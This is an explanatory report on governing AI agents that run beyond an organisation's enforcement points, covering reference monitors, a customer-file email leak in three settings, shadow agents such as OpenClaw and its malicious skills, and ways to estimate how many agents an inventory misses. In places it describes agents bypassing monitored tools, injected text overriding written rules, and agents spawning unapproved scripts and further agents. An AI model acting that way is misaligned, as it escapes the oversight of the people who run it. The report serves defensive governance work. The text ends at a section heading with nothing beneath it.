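# Governing AI agents that run outside a platform's enforcement boundary

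## What an enforcement boundary is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software with limited supervision. It might book travel, change code or answer customers' letters, working out the steps as it goes. Companies, platforms and governments want rules for what agents may do, but a rule binds an unwilling operator (the person or organisation running the agent) only where somebody can block the action. An enforcement boundary separates the actions a given party can block from those it can't.

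Being an agent is a matter of degree. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as more of an agent the more directly it acts in the world towards long-range goals and the less humans intervene or specify the method. An image classifier ranks low, and a language model that can send email for its user ranks higher. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts: the model, which does the planning; the harness, a program that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds back the results; and the scaffold, software that gives the model access to tools and memory. The harness can run on an employee's laptop while the model runs on another company's servers, and where each part runs largely determines who can interfere with the agent.

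Visibility is information about which agents exist, who runs them and what they do. Control is the ability to prevent, limit or stop an agent's actions, whether or not its operator agrees. A security team that reads a log of last night's activity has visibility but not control. Chan and colleagues, who argue for more visibility, concede that it is not enough alone, because people harmed by agents may understand what happened and still have no power to intervene.

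An enforcement point is a place an action must pass through, where some party can refuse it. A log is not an enforcement point because nobody can refuse an action there, and neither is a filter that the agent can bypass. Network security uses a similar term. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes a "policy enforcement point" that opens, monitors and closes connections between a user or program and a resource, on instructions from a separate component that makes the decision.

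A party's enforcement boundary is the set of actions that must pass through enforcement points the party holds. It encloses actions, not machines or agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the boundary at which a mechanism works determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. A party's visibility can extend well past its boundary, because it may also learn of actions from an invoice, a complaint or somebody else's log.

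An employee might ask an agent to prepare a report, and the agent might open a file of customer records and email it to an address outside the company. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that reading a database is innocuous by itself, but a database read followed by an external email may be a leak. Inspecting either step alone would not reveal it. Whether anyone can stop the email depends on where the agent runs and whose accounts it uses.

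### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea predates AI agents by half a century. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and commissioned a panel to work out how. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered the main threat to be a legitimate user who writes a program to reach data above their clearance. A barrier around the system doesn't stop someone already inside it, so the panel favoured a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what its user may do. The list can take the form of a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

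Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements this. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can defeat it. The system must always invoke it, because any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in every case.

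The report applied these tests to the HIS 635, a computer then on the market, with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. The design still failed if the operating system itself was treated as the monitor. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

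*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the "always invoked" requirement as a general principle called complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

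Saltzer and Schroeder also considered reliably recording breaches instead of preventing them. They compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still take the papers, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage. They wrote that computer systems rarely relied on this approach because a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the record. A log of an agent's actions similarly records breaches without preventing them, and it has the same weakness if the agent can edit it.

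Many attempts to govern agents fall short of Anderson's requirements. The simplest is a written rule in the agent's instructions, such as "never email customer data". *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that such a rule cannot serve as a reference monitor because it reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should govern, and that text can override the rule however carefully it is worded. The check has to sit outside the model and cover every path the agent can take.

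Some commercial products put the check outside the model but inside the agent's program. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes governance platforms that developers import as code libraries, among them Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Any code with access to the same process can change the rules, skip the check or call a tool directly. Other products gather policies and risk signals from across a company and, according to *Faramesh* (2026), rely on downstream systems to refuse actions. Both papers promote their own replacements, which is a reason to discount their judgments of rivals, but the architectural objection follows from the 1972 requirements.

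Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary from enforced compliance. Under voluntary compliance, the agent chooses whether to call the component that checks its actions, while under enforced compliance every action must pass through that component. Enforcement holds only while the agent stays in the environment its operator built. An agent that can write code could write a small function that sends email directly, bypassing the email tool that the company monitors. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) therefore treats complete mediation and the absence of alternative routes as assumptions about a particular deployment. Someone has to close the other routes to make those assumptions true, because a policy document cannot.

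### Who holds the enforcement points

An agent's action usually crosses equipment belonging to several parties. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, separates the network, identity, the device and data as places where a company can enforce a decision. Chan and colleagues look beyond the company, to the businesses that serve models, rent out computing hardware or run the websites that agents use. Between them these accounts suggest seven parties:

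- The model provider, which runs the model and answers requests for its output, sees the text that the agent sends to the model and the actions that the model proposes, and can refuse to answer.
- The agent platform, on which a customer builds and runs agents, sees each tool call it carries out and can decline to carry it out.
- The identity provider, which issues and checks credentials (secrets or signed tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission), sees which account asks for access to which system and can withhold or withdraw the credential.
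- The device manager, typically an employer's IT department working through software on the machine, sees which programs run and which files they open, and can block them.
- The network operator sees where connections go, and their contents if it can decrypt them, and can refuse the connection.
- The hosting company, which rents out the computer on which an agent runs, sees who the customer is and how much computing the customer uses, and can shut the machine down.
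- The relying service, meaning the website, mail server or other system that receives the agent's request, sees that request and can decline to serve it.

Each of these powers has limits in practice, which a later section describes, and some parties can see more of an agent's activity than others. Chan and colleagues note that whoever serves the agent to its users can generally see all its inputs and outputs, while a relying service sees only the part that concerns its own service. According to NIST, an enforcement point also cannot apply rules beyond its own place in the flow of traffic. NIST compares this to an airport where passengers pass through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted.

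One company can control several enforcement points at once. In May, Microsoft (2026) began general sales of Agent 365, which connects an agent platform, an identity service, device management and network controls. A customer that buys the whole set has a wide boundary, but it covers only the customer's own accounts, machines and networks.

### One email in three settings

In setting (a), the agent runs on the employer's platform. It reads the customer file through a connection the platform supplies, the model proposes an email with the file attached, and the platform sends the message through the company's mail account. The employer can stop the email at several points. The platform can block the tool call, the identity provider can withhold the credential for the mail account, and the company mail server can hold the message.

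An enforcement point may still let through an action it should stop. Kaptein and colleagues write a rule as a function π(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s the step it proposes and Σ a record that the company keeps across all its agents. The output, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the step breaks the rule. Ordinary access control uses only A and the type of s, so it returns 0 if this agent may send email and 1 if it may not. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email passes both checks, so it can email the records outside the company.

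Their sample rule against leaks takes the history into account. It gives any step that sends data outside a score equal to the highest sensitivity rating of the data already accessed, divided by the maximum possible rating. If the customer file rates 4 out of 5, the email scores 0.8, and the platform can block it or ask a person to approve it.

Restrictions can also be lost between two systems that each work correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential and finds it valid, so it has no basis for refusing a message to Bob.

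In setting (b), the employee has installed an agent on a work laptop. The harness runs on the laptop and calls a commercial model over the internet, and the agent sends the message from the employee's private webmail account. Neither the employer's agent platform nor its mail server is involved. The file also leaves the company earlier than in (a), or at least to a different recipient, because the agent sends the file's contents to an outside model provider before any email exists. *HGC* (2026), a proposal for keeping control when a company changes agent suppliers, counts sending a confidential document to a cloud model as an action that crosses the company's boundary, even if the model never uses a tool.

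The employer still manages the laptop and perhaps the network. Microsoft says its device-management software can block common ways of running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its network controls can restrict local agents to approved web destinations. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, has since reported that Microsoft's on-device protection also covers Claude Code, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI, and that IT departments can require local agents to run inside a sealed Windows container. These are a vendor's descriptions of its features, not measurements of how many agents they catch. The controls also target named agents on a particular operating system, so an unfamiliar agent may run unhindered until somebody adds it or restricts the laptop to approved software.

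The model provider receives the customer records as text and can refuse to continue, but it controls only requests to the model. If the model has already written a script that sends the file, the laptop can run the script without another request to the model.

In setting (c), the employee has copied the file to a private computer and runs an open-weight model there, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The developer receives no requests from this use and cannot refuse any of it. The employer has no software on the computer and no authority over the home network. Kaptein and colleagues write that an organisation that does not control the environment in which an agent runs can only check logs afterwards, and here the employer does not receive logs. Its last chance to refuse was when the file left company systems.

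The email still passes through the home internet provider and the mail service. The internet provider sees an encrypted connection to the mail service and could block it, but this would also block everything else the household does with that service. The mail service sees the sender, the recipient and the attachment, and can decline to deliver the email. If the employee had rented a server for the agent, the hosting company could also shut it down. Chan and colleagues look to compute providers and relying services for oversight of agents that people run for themselves, but they expect compute providers to notice large deployments, which would not include one agent sending one email.

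| Setting | Who can see the email | Who can refuse it | Employer's last chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Employer's platform, company mail | Agent platform, model provider, company mail server | The same three, and the identity provider | When the agent sends the email |
| (b) Work laptop, commercial model, private webmail | Model provider, webmail service; device manager if its software covers the agent; network operator (destination, sometimes contents) | The same four, within the same limits | When the agent sends the email, if device or network controls cover it |
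| (c) Private machine, open-weight model, private webmail | Webmail service; home internet provider (destination only) | The same two | When the file leaves company systems |

Refusal has to come before delivery in all three settings. Zhou and Zhang write that withdrawing an agent's access can prevent future reads but cannot recall information that a recipient already has. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed mechanisms that would keep "strings" on information after its release, and found the few that existed in 1975 incomplete.

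### "Outside" is relative to a party

Calling an agent "outside the enforcement boundary" makes little sense without naming whose boundary. The agent in (b) runs on a laptop whose controls do not cover it, so it is outside the employer's boundary when it sends the email, but it is inside the model provider's for as long as it needs the model. The agent in (c) is outside the model developer's boundary too, but its email still has to pass through a mail service. An agent that only rearranges files on its owner's disk, and never touches anyone else's system, can be outside every boundary except its owner's. Because the boundary encloses actions, an agent can be inside the employer's boundary when it sends one message through company mail and outside it when it sends the next through a private account.

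An agent can be inside somebody's enforcement boundary without its employer's rules applying there. NIST notes that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outside actors, although it may reach some of them through a special relationship, usually a contract. In *HGC*, the company may delegate enforcement to trusted services but stays responsible for how they behave. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Other parties hold more of the available controls with each step away from the single organisation.

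The company with reason to refuse an action may therefore not be the one with the power to refuse it. In setting (b), the employer knows that the customer file is confidential but might not see it leave. The model provider receives the file's text but often cannot tell that the recipient should not have it.

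## Why people run agents that their organisation has not approved

Shadow IT is technology that people use at work without the IT department's approval, such as a private Dropbox folder or a home-made spreadsheet that a whole team relies on. A shadow agent, meaning an agent used inside an organisation without its approval, is a recent form of shadow IT. Researchers have studied shadow IT for more than a decade but have only begun to study shadow agents, so most of the evidence about people's motives comes from studies of older tools.

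### Shadow IT before agents

Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024) studied the Dutch branch of a large professional services company in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*. In spring 2023 they invited 2,000 employees to a survey, analysed 450 complete responses and interviewed 32 people. Up to 63% of respondents reported shadow IT, depending on the type of tool and its purpose. Respondents in every department and at every rank reported it.

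The company had a policy that staff should use company tools for work, but enforced it lightly. Employees could install other software after typing in a reason. The company regularly checked installed software against a blocklist and emailed anyone in breach. It could detect that somebody used a tool, but not whether they used it for work or for private purposes, which the policy implicitly allowed.

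Ten of the 32 interviewees said they needed a function that the approved tools lacked. Eight were used to a particular program, five described workarounds to finish a task, and four said a client had required the tool. Twenty-three mentioned data leaks, so most understood the danger, but 17 did not know the company's policy on the subject. The interviewees were volunteers at one firm describing their own behaviour. One remarked midway through the interview that people would "really get punished for this kind of stuff", so some probably held back.

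Forbidding unapproved technology may not stop people from installing it. In *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy*, Castellano, Felden and Pinsker (2022) had 229 finance executives read about a fictional company whose policy allowed only approved technology. A vendor was offering a useful analytics tool. The IT department would take several weeks to buy and install it, but the executive could do this alone in half a day. The executives rated how likely they were to install the tool themselves on a scale from 0 to 10. The Germans averaged 5.95 and the Italians 4.62.

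The researchers then told some participants that three warnings could lead to dismissal, and others that a violator would have a meeting with the head of department. The averages fell to 4.46 and 3.45, but the threat of dismissal did not have a significantly greater effect than the threat of a meeting. Every participant was told of one of these two consequences, so part of the fall may come from asking the question again. Finally, participants learned that other people's downloads of the tool had caused either many data breaches or none. Those who heard of breaches were clearly less willing to install it. General awareness of cybersecurity did not make participants less willing, and the German executives who scored high on it were at first more willing than their less aware colleagues.

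*Understanding Shadow IT usage intention*, an online survey that recruited mainly through LinkedIn, also found that sanctions had no influence on people's intention to use shadow IT, while a tool's expected usefulness and ease of use did. Both studies measured what people said they would do, and both tested threats, which leave the choice with the employee. An enforcement point removes that choice on the systems it covers, so weak results for sanctions don't show that blocking fails.

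### What changes with agents

Many employees already use AI in ways their employer has not approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* that two-thirds of workers used unapproved AI tools. These figures include people who paste text into a chatbot, so the share who run agents must be smaller.

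Unlike a private Dropbox folder, which holds whatever an employee puts in it, an agent can open further files, run commands and send messages, all with the rights of the person who started it. A file server that checks the user's identity will therefore let the agent read any file the employee is entitled to read. The employee does not need to buy anything, either. According to Canale and Soulis, a working agent fits in a few dozen lines of Python, with no installer for the IT department to notice.

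Agents also leave things behind. In the course of a task an agent may write a script, schedule it to run every night, install software packages or set up a further agent, and nobody has approved any of these either. Canale and Soulis model the result. Let X be the number of unapproved items in a company in a given month and A the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, each of whom adds ρ items a month. A share δ of the stock disappears monthly because the company removes it or people abandon it. A fraction φ of the items are themselves agents of some kind, and each of those creates σ new items a month. Then:

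X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X + ρ · A

If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock levels off. If it is larger, the stock grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents. In one of the paper's illustrations, σφ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, so existing items alone would make the stock grow by 5% a month. Raising δ to 0.15 makes the stock level off, but still at ten unapproved items per employee if ρ is 0.5 and every employee uses an agent. These values are invented. Any claim that shadow agents are multiplying by themselves depends on σ, the rate at which these items reproduce without a person involved, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of it.

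### OpenClaw

The best-known case is OpenClaw, which spread in early 2026. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) traces it to a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It ran on the user's own computer, took instructions over WhatsApp and carried them out through shell commands and file operations. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw two days later. The new version worked with models from several suppliers and came with a marketplace for add-ons called skills.

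Users download OpenClaw's code and install it locally, according to the law firm Steptoe. To work as designed, the agent needs access to all files and folders, passwords and other credentials, and the browser's history and cookies, according to *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. This broad access also makes the agent useful. A person can message it from a phone and leave it working on the laptop at home or in the office.

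That access makes any flaw serious. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes one that let an attacker take control of a user's OpenClaw and run code on the machine once the user clicked a malicious link. Li and colleagues report that an initial audit of the marketplace found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%, and that the number of malicious skills later reached 1,184.

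OpenClaw spread faster than most IT departments write policies. Within four days of its final renaming, it had gained 60,000 stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site where users star projects they like or want to find again. By 3 March it had 250,829, more than the 243,438 that React, a widely used programming library, had collected in ten years. Stars don't measure installations, and Li and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of adoption by companies. In China, enthusiasm spread well beyond programmers. Nearly a thousand people reportedly queued at the headquarters of Tencent, a technology company, to have engineers install OpenClaw for free, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026), and districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi proposed incentive packages.

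Some companies acted before their employees started using OpenClaw. The head of Massive, which sells internet proxy tools, warned employees about it on 26 January, before any of them had installed it, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. At Valere, a software company, an employee posted about OpenClaw on 29 January in an internal channel for sharing new tools, and the company's president quickly replied that its use was strictly banned. The South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun also banned it, according to OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

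China's National Vulnerability Database issued a warning in early February about badly configured OpenClaw installations. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices in March against installing OpenClaw on office devices. For some employees, the ban extended to personal phones that used the company's network. Once such a phone switches to mobile data, the employer can no longer block its connections.

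These reports don't include figures for how many people stopped using OpenClaw. The project gained about 4,000 stars a day between 3 and 24 March, a period that includes the Chinese notices, and fewer than 1,000 a day afterwards. Li and colleagues note that the slowdown coincided with growing press coverage of its security problems. Star counts are not evidence of whether the bans worked, because stars come from all over the world and people who delete the program have no reason to withdraw theirs.

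### Whether enforcement drives agents out of view

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, argue that strict enforcement causes the evasion it was meant to prevent. Suppose a company's systems refuse every agent that lacks a company-issued credential. This blocks hostile agents, but it also blocks an agent that an employee set up for a legitimate task without getting a credential. The employee still has to do the task, so they move the agent to a channel where the company keeps no logs and cannot apply its policies. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung think better engineering would not solve this, because a requirement strict enough to exclude untrustworthy agents will also exclude honest ones whose owners lack the resources to meet it, and a looser requirement reduces security.

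Otsuka and colleagues claim that blocked users move elsewhere, but offer no data on how many do. Canale and Soulis make the same claim, also without data, to explain why their detection software shows users a notice instead of blocking the agent.

Some people evade blocks. One of van Acken and colleagues' interviewees said that if a website is blocked, "you grab your phone, where it is not blocked". *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found secret use of generative AI among the eight participants whose employers had banned it. They were unwilling to give up the gain in productivity, which mattered even more because of their disability. One participant, to whom colleagues sometimes report, had "turned a blind eye" to such use.

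It is much harder to show that blocking leaves an organisation worse off. If 100 employees run an agent on company laptops, where the security team can see it, a block might make 80 of them stop and 20 move to private machines, where the team cannot. If hidden use is no riskier than visible use, the block has cut the total risk by 80%. It would have increased the risk only if each hidden user were more than five times as dangerous as a visible one, which is conceivable where the private machine is badly secured and holds customer data. The shadow IT studies did not measure what share of people move or how much more dangerous their use becomes when they do. Canale and Soulis quote a model of staff bringing their own AI to work in which prohibition leaves risk close to where it started, but its result depends on the parameters its makers chose.

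The shadow IT research also suggests that enforcement is not the main reason people hide their use. At the Dutch company, shadow IT was common even though the rules were lenient. More than half of the interviewees didn't know the policy, so it can hardly have led them to hide anything. In the survey, 76% reported no use of private devices or private email, the obvious way to get around the controls on a managed laptop, though people may have been reluctant to admit it. Workers also have their own reasons for keeping quiet about AI. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn that Canale and Soulis cite, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

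Whether people evade a block also depends on whether they can move their work off company systems. Once customer records are on a private computer, as in the third email setting above, blocking agents on the work laptop does little except hide the agent from the company. If the records cannot leave company systems, a private agent has far less data to work with. Otsuka and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against a company that blocks agents but leaves its data easy to take away, and weaker where the company controls the data itself.

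Valere learned of its employee's interest in an agent because the employee posted about it openly. After a flat ban, the next person to find a promising agent might not mention it, and the company would lose information that detection software can't replace.

### Whether an approved route removes the motive

If people turn to unapproved tools because they need them for their work, a good approved tool should remove much of the temptation. Haag and Eckhardt (2024), in *Dealing Effectively with Shadow IT by Managing Both Cybersecurity and User Needs*, advise IT leaders to improve users' experience as well as reduce the security threat. This advice fits the reasons that van Acken and colleagues collected, among which missing functions came first, and the scenario that Castellano and colleagues wrote, in which the temptation came from a wait of several weeks.

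But the Dutch company already had an approved route. Staff could submit a program to an online service desk, which would accredit it once it passed checks on matters such as licences and the vendor. Few did. One interviewee said, "I don't even know who IT is", and expected a negotiation that might end in a refusal, which would stop the client's project. Employees also reported using Google Drive, Dropbox and WeTransfer even though the company offered well-supported equivalent cloud storage, perhaps because they were used to those services at home. For employees to use an approved route, it has to be quick and well known, and they have to expect a yes.

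People may also run unapproved agents because the approved version lacks what they want. Two cybersecurity experts told Fortune (2026) that people were excited about OpenClaw because it had no restrictions. If a company offers a similar agent without access to passwords, browser sessions and most files, that agent can do less, and some employees will notice. Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran mainly on the user's own machine and had security suited to a large organisation.

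Many employees only want help with a report or a spreadsheet, and they may still switch to an approved agent if they are offered one. In Canale and Soulis's model, this reduces the number of people using unapproved agents, and therefore how quickly new unapproved items appear. It doesn't affect the scripts and agents that earlier users left running, which the company has to find and remove.

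## How inventories are built and how much they miss

Before a company can remove an agent that somebody left running, it has to find the agent. An inventory is a list of known agents, and its coverage is the share of all existing agents that it includes. Coverage is harder to work out than the number of entries, because it also depends on how many agents nobody has found.

### Six ways to look for agents

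The easiest agents to list are those built on a platform the company administers, because the platform needs a record of each agent to run it. The list can include each agent's name, creator and permitted tools, but it omits every agent built elsewhere. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that controls based on such a list reach only agents whose owners follow the rules, and that the other agents matter more. Both authors work for a company that builds agent controls.

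They add that if a platform blocks every action that nobody has defined, administrators can use a log of the blocked attempts to see what agents are trying to do. They recommend one row for each type of action instead of one for each attempt, because a blocked agent may retry in a loop until it fills the log. The log covers only agents that ask the platform for permission.

Records of access grants reach further, because they can reveal an agent on a server that the company has never heard of. When an employee connects an outside app to a company mailbox or code store, the company's identity provider can record who approved the connection and what the app may do, wherever the app runs. The record does not show whether the app is an agent or a simple calendar tool. An agent that uses the employee's own password, browser session or token needs no new grant, and Oswal and Cadeddu point out that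 its actions then look the same in every log as the employee's.

A third method is to scan the computers the company manages. Huang, in *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*, suggests searching them for code libraries for building agents, add-ons to programming tools, software that runs models locally and files that connect a model to outside tools. In August, Microsoft (2026) described a preview feature that looks for seven named programs, including OpenClaw, ChatGPT Desktop and Ollama Desktop. The feature shows how many devices and users have each program and when somebody last used it, but it can block only OpenClaw. Searching by name can flag programs that are not agents, such as Ollama, which runs models, and can miss agents that have no name to search for, such as a short Python script somebody wrote last week.

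Scans also miss agents inside containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. Huang describes a demonstration in which a developer ran Claude Code, a coding agent, inside a container with access to a live code repository. Security software on the laptop could detect the container but not the agent. The demonstration came from TraceForce, which sells discovery software and sponsored Huang's article. TraceForce's remedy is to install a second scanner in each container as it starts, because a later scan would miss an agent that had already finished its work.

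Network logs show which addresses a machine contacts, how often and how much data it sends. Regular requests to a model provider suggest that some program on the machine is using a model. Huang is inconsistent about whether an agent's requests stand out, calling them indistinguishable from a developer looking up documentation in one passage and "highly distinctive" in another. Encryption hides the contents of requests unless the company decrypts its traffic, so the logs alone rarely distinguish an agent from an ordinary program that calls a model. They also miss an agent whose model runs on the same machine. If an employee uses a personal account to set up an agent on an outside automation service such as Zapier, the agent may never touch the company's network.

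Spending records can reveal some of these hidden agents. Invoices from model providers, cloud bills and expense claims show who pays for models and roughly how much they use, and a jump in one team's bill may be the first sign of an agent running overnight. But a bill doesn't show how many agents it covers, if any. Free accounts, personal subscriptions and open-weight models on an employee's own hardware don't produce a company bill.

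The company can also ask its staff. Employees can explain what an agent is for and who looks after it, which a scan can't show. They can also report agents on private machines. But they have to know what they are using and be willing to say so, and many workers hide their use of AI.

These methods also count different things. A device scan counts installed programs, an access log counts permissions and an invoice counts accounts, so someone has to match the records that refer to the same agent. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this matching harder than finding candidates, and more useful, because ungoverned agents turn up where the sources disagree. A running program that holds a company credential but appears in none of the company's code needs investigating, whereas code for an agent that nobody deployed is harmless. Oswal and Cadeddu have written software for this comparison but have not yet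 connected it to their running system, and report no results from it.

### Estimating the agents nobody has found

The overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of how many agents both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half the second batch is marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

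Suppose a device scan finds 120 agents and network logs reveal 90, of which 45 also appear in the scan. The scan has therefore found half of the agents in the logs. If it has found half of all agents too, there are 240. In general, if the first search finds n₁ agents, the second finds n₂ and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 90 / 45 = 240

The company knows of 120 + 90 − 45 = 165 distinct agents. Its coverage is 165/240, or about 69%, and about 75 agents remain undiscovered. Even under ideal conditions, the estimate depends partly on which agents the searches happened to find. With numbers this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 200 to 276 agents, so coverage could be between 60% and 82%.

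The calculation assumes that the population stays the same between the two searches, which is doubtful for agents that exist only for the length of a task. It also assumes that the company can tell when two records refer to the same agent. If it recognised only 36 of the 45 matches, the estimate would rise to 300 even though the number of agents had not changed.

The most serious problem is that some agents are easier to find than others, whichever method the company uses. A well-known program that runs on an office laptop and calls a commercial model all day will probably appear in both the scan and the logs. A home-made script that runs in a container once a month may appear in neither. The table shows a hypothetical company with 100 agents that are easy to find and 320 that are hard to find. The scan finds 80% of the easy group and the logs reveal 50%, while each method finds 12.5% of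 the hard group.

| | Agents that exist | In the device scan | In the network logs | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Hard to find | 320 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| All agents | 420 | 120 | 90 | 45 |

The bottom row has the same 120, 90 and 45 as before, so the formula still gives 240. But the company has 420 agents, so its coverage is 39% instead of 69%. Agents that are easy to find turn up in both searches and inflate the overlap, which makes each search look more thorough than it is.

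The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the scan reaches some agents that could never appear in the logs and the logs reveal others that the scan could never reach, which shrinks the overlap. Two searches alone can't show which error is larger, but a third source that works differently, such as expense claims, gives some indication. If the claims turn up many agents that neither search found, the estimate was probably too low.

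An estimate based on the overlap between two methods leaves out agents that neither method could ever find. If employees ran another 500 agents on home computers, the scan would still find 120, the logs would still show 90, and the estimate would still be 240. Most of the machines and networks that a company can search are ones where it can also block an action, so its estimate misses many of the agents beyond its enforcement boundary.

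### What surveys of companies show

Companies rarely publish the figures needed to calculate how many of their agents their inventories cover, so most public evidence about unknown agents comes from surveys. The most quoted is *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In it, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, including 41% who had done so more than once.

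The survey ran online in January and drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals, according to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026). Token Security, which sells software that discovers AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. In August, Token's Simko (2026) used the results in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* to argue for buying that kind of software.

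The survey found that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents. The press release's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an agent is no longer unknown once discovered. The definition of an agent is also loose. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the 82% as having found at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT did not know about. Simko describes agents or workflows created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. An automated workflow that summarises a mailbox every Friday might count under either description. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments, where 51% had found them.

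The two main figures are compatible, although the association treats them as a contradiction. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents claimed good visibility and had also come across an agent they didn't know about. A company that searches well will find unknown agents, while one that never looks can truthfully report finding none. A security team that found three unknown agents last spring and added them to its list may have good reason to be confident now. The 82% figure also doesn't measure how many agents were missed, since a company that missed one agent in a thousand counts the same as one that missed most of them.

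Another reason for caution about the survey's answers is that none of the 65% who reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year said it had done no material harm to the business. Minor incidents are common in most areas of security, so respondents may have counted only harmful incidents, or the questions may have led them towards that answer.

Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned a second Cloud Security Alliance survey that asked about the lists themselves. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry or inventory of their agents, 32% had records that were not real-time, and another 32% planned to build one within a year. Of the rest, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. The two surveys had different respondents, but it is hard to see how 68% of companies could have a complete view of their agents if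 only about a fifth keep a current list. "High visibility" probably means that people feel they know roughly what is running.

Inventories also become inaccurate when agents stay listed or keep running after their purpose has ended. In the Token survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. An inventory can therefore overstate the number of agents in use while missing some that still hold working credentials.

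Surveys like these can show that many security staff who answer questions about agents have discovered one they didn't know about, but not what share of agents companies miss. To measure that share, someone independent has to look for agents missing from an organisation's list.

### The US federal inventories

Auditors have done this with the US government's AI inventories. These list uses of AI, not just agents, so a fraud-detection model that cannot act is listed alongside agents. They are still the best-audited example of a large organisation trying to list its own AI.

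An executive order of December 2020 first required agencies to list their uses of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act put the requirement into law two years later. The White House budget office, OMB, sets the details. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to report every use from development to retirement, whether they had built the system or bought it, and to include a use when in doubt. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and most basic and applied research are exempt. Agencies may keep an entry out of the public version on legal grounds, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

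The guidance also names 20 common uses that an agency can report collectively, including generating code, booking travel and managing security controls. OMB considers it impracticable to list every instance of AI in commercial software. An agency whose staff run a thousand coding agents could therefore report them all in one line, unless it judged a particular use to be high-impact, a category with extra duties.

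#### What the auditors found missing

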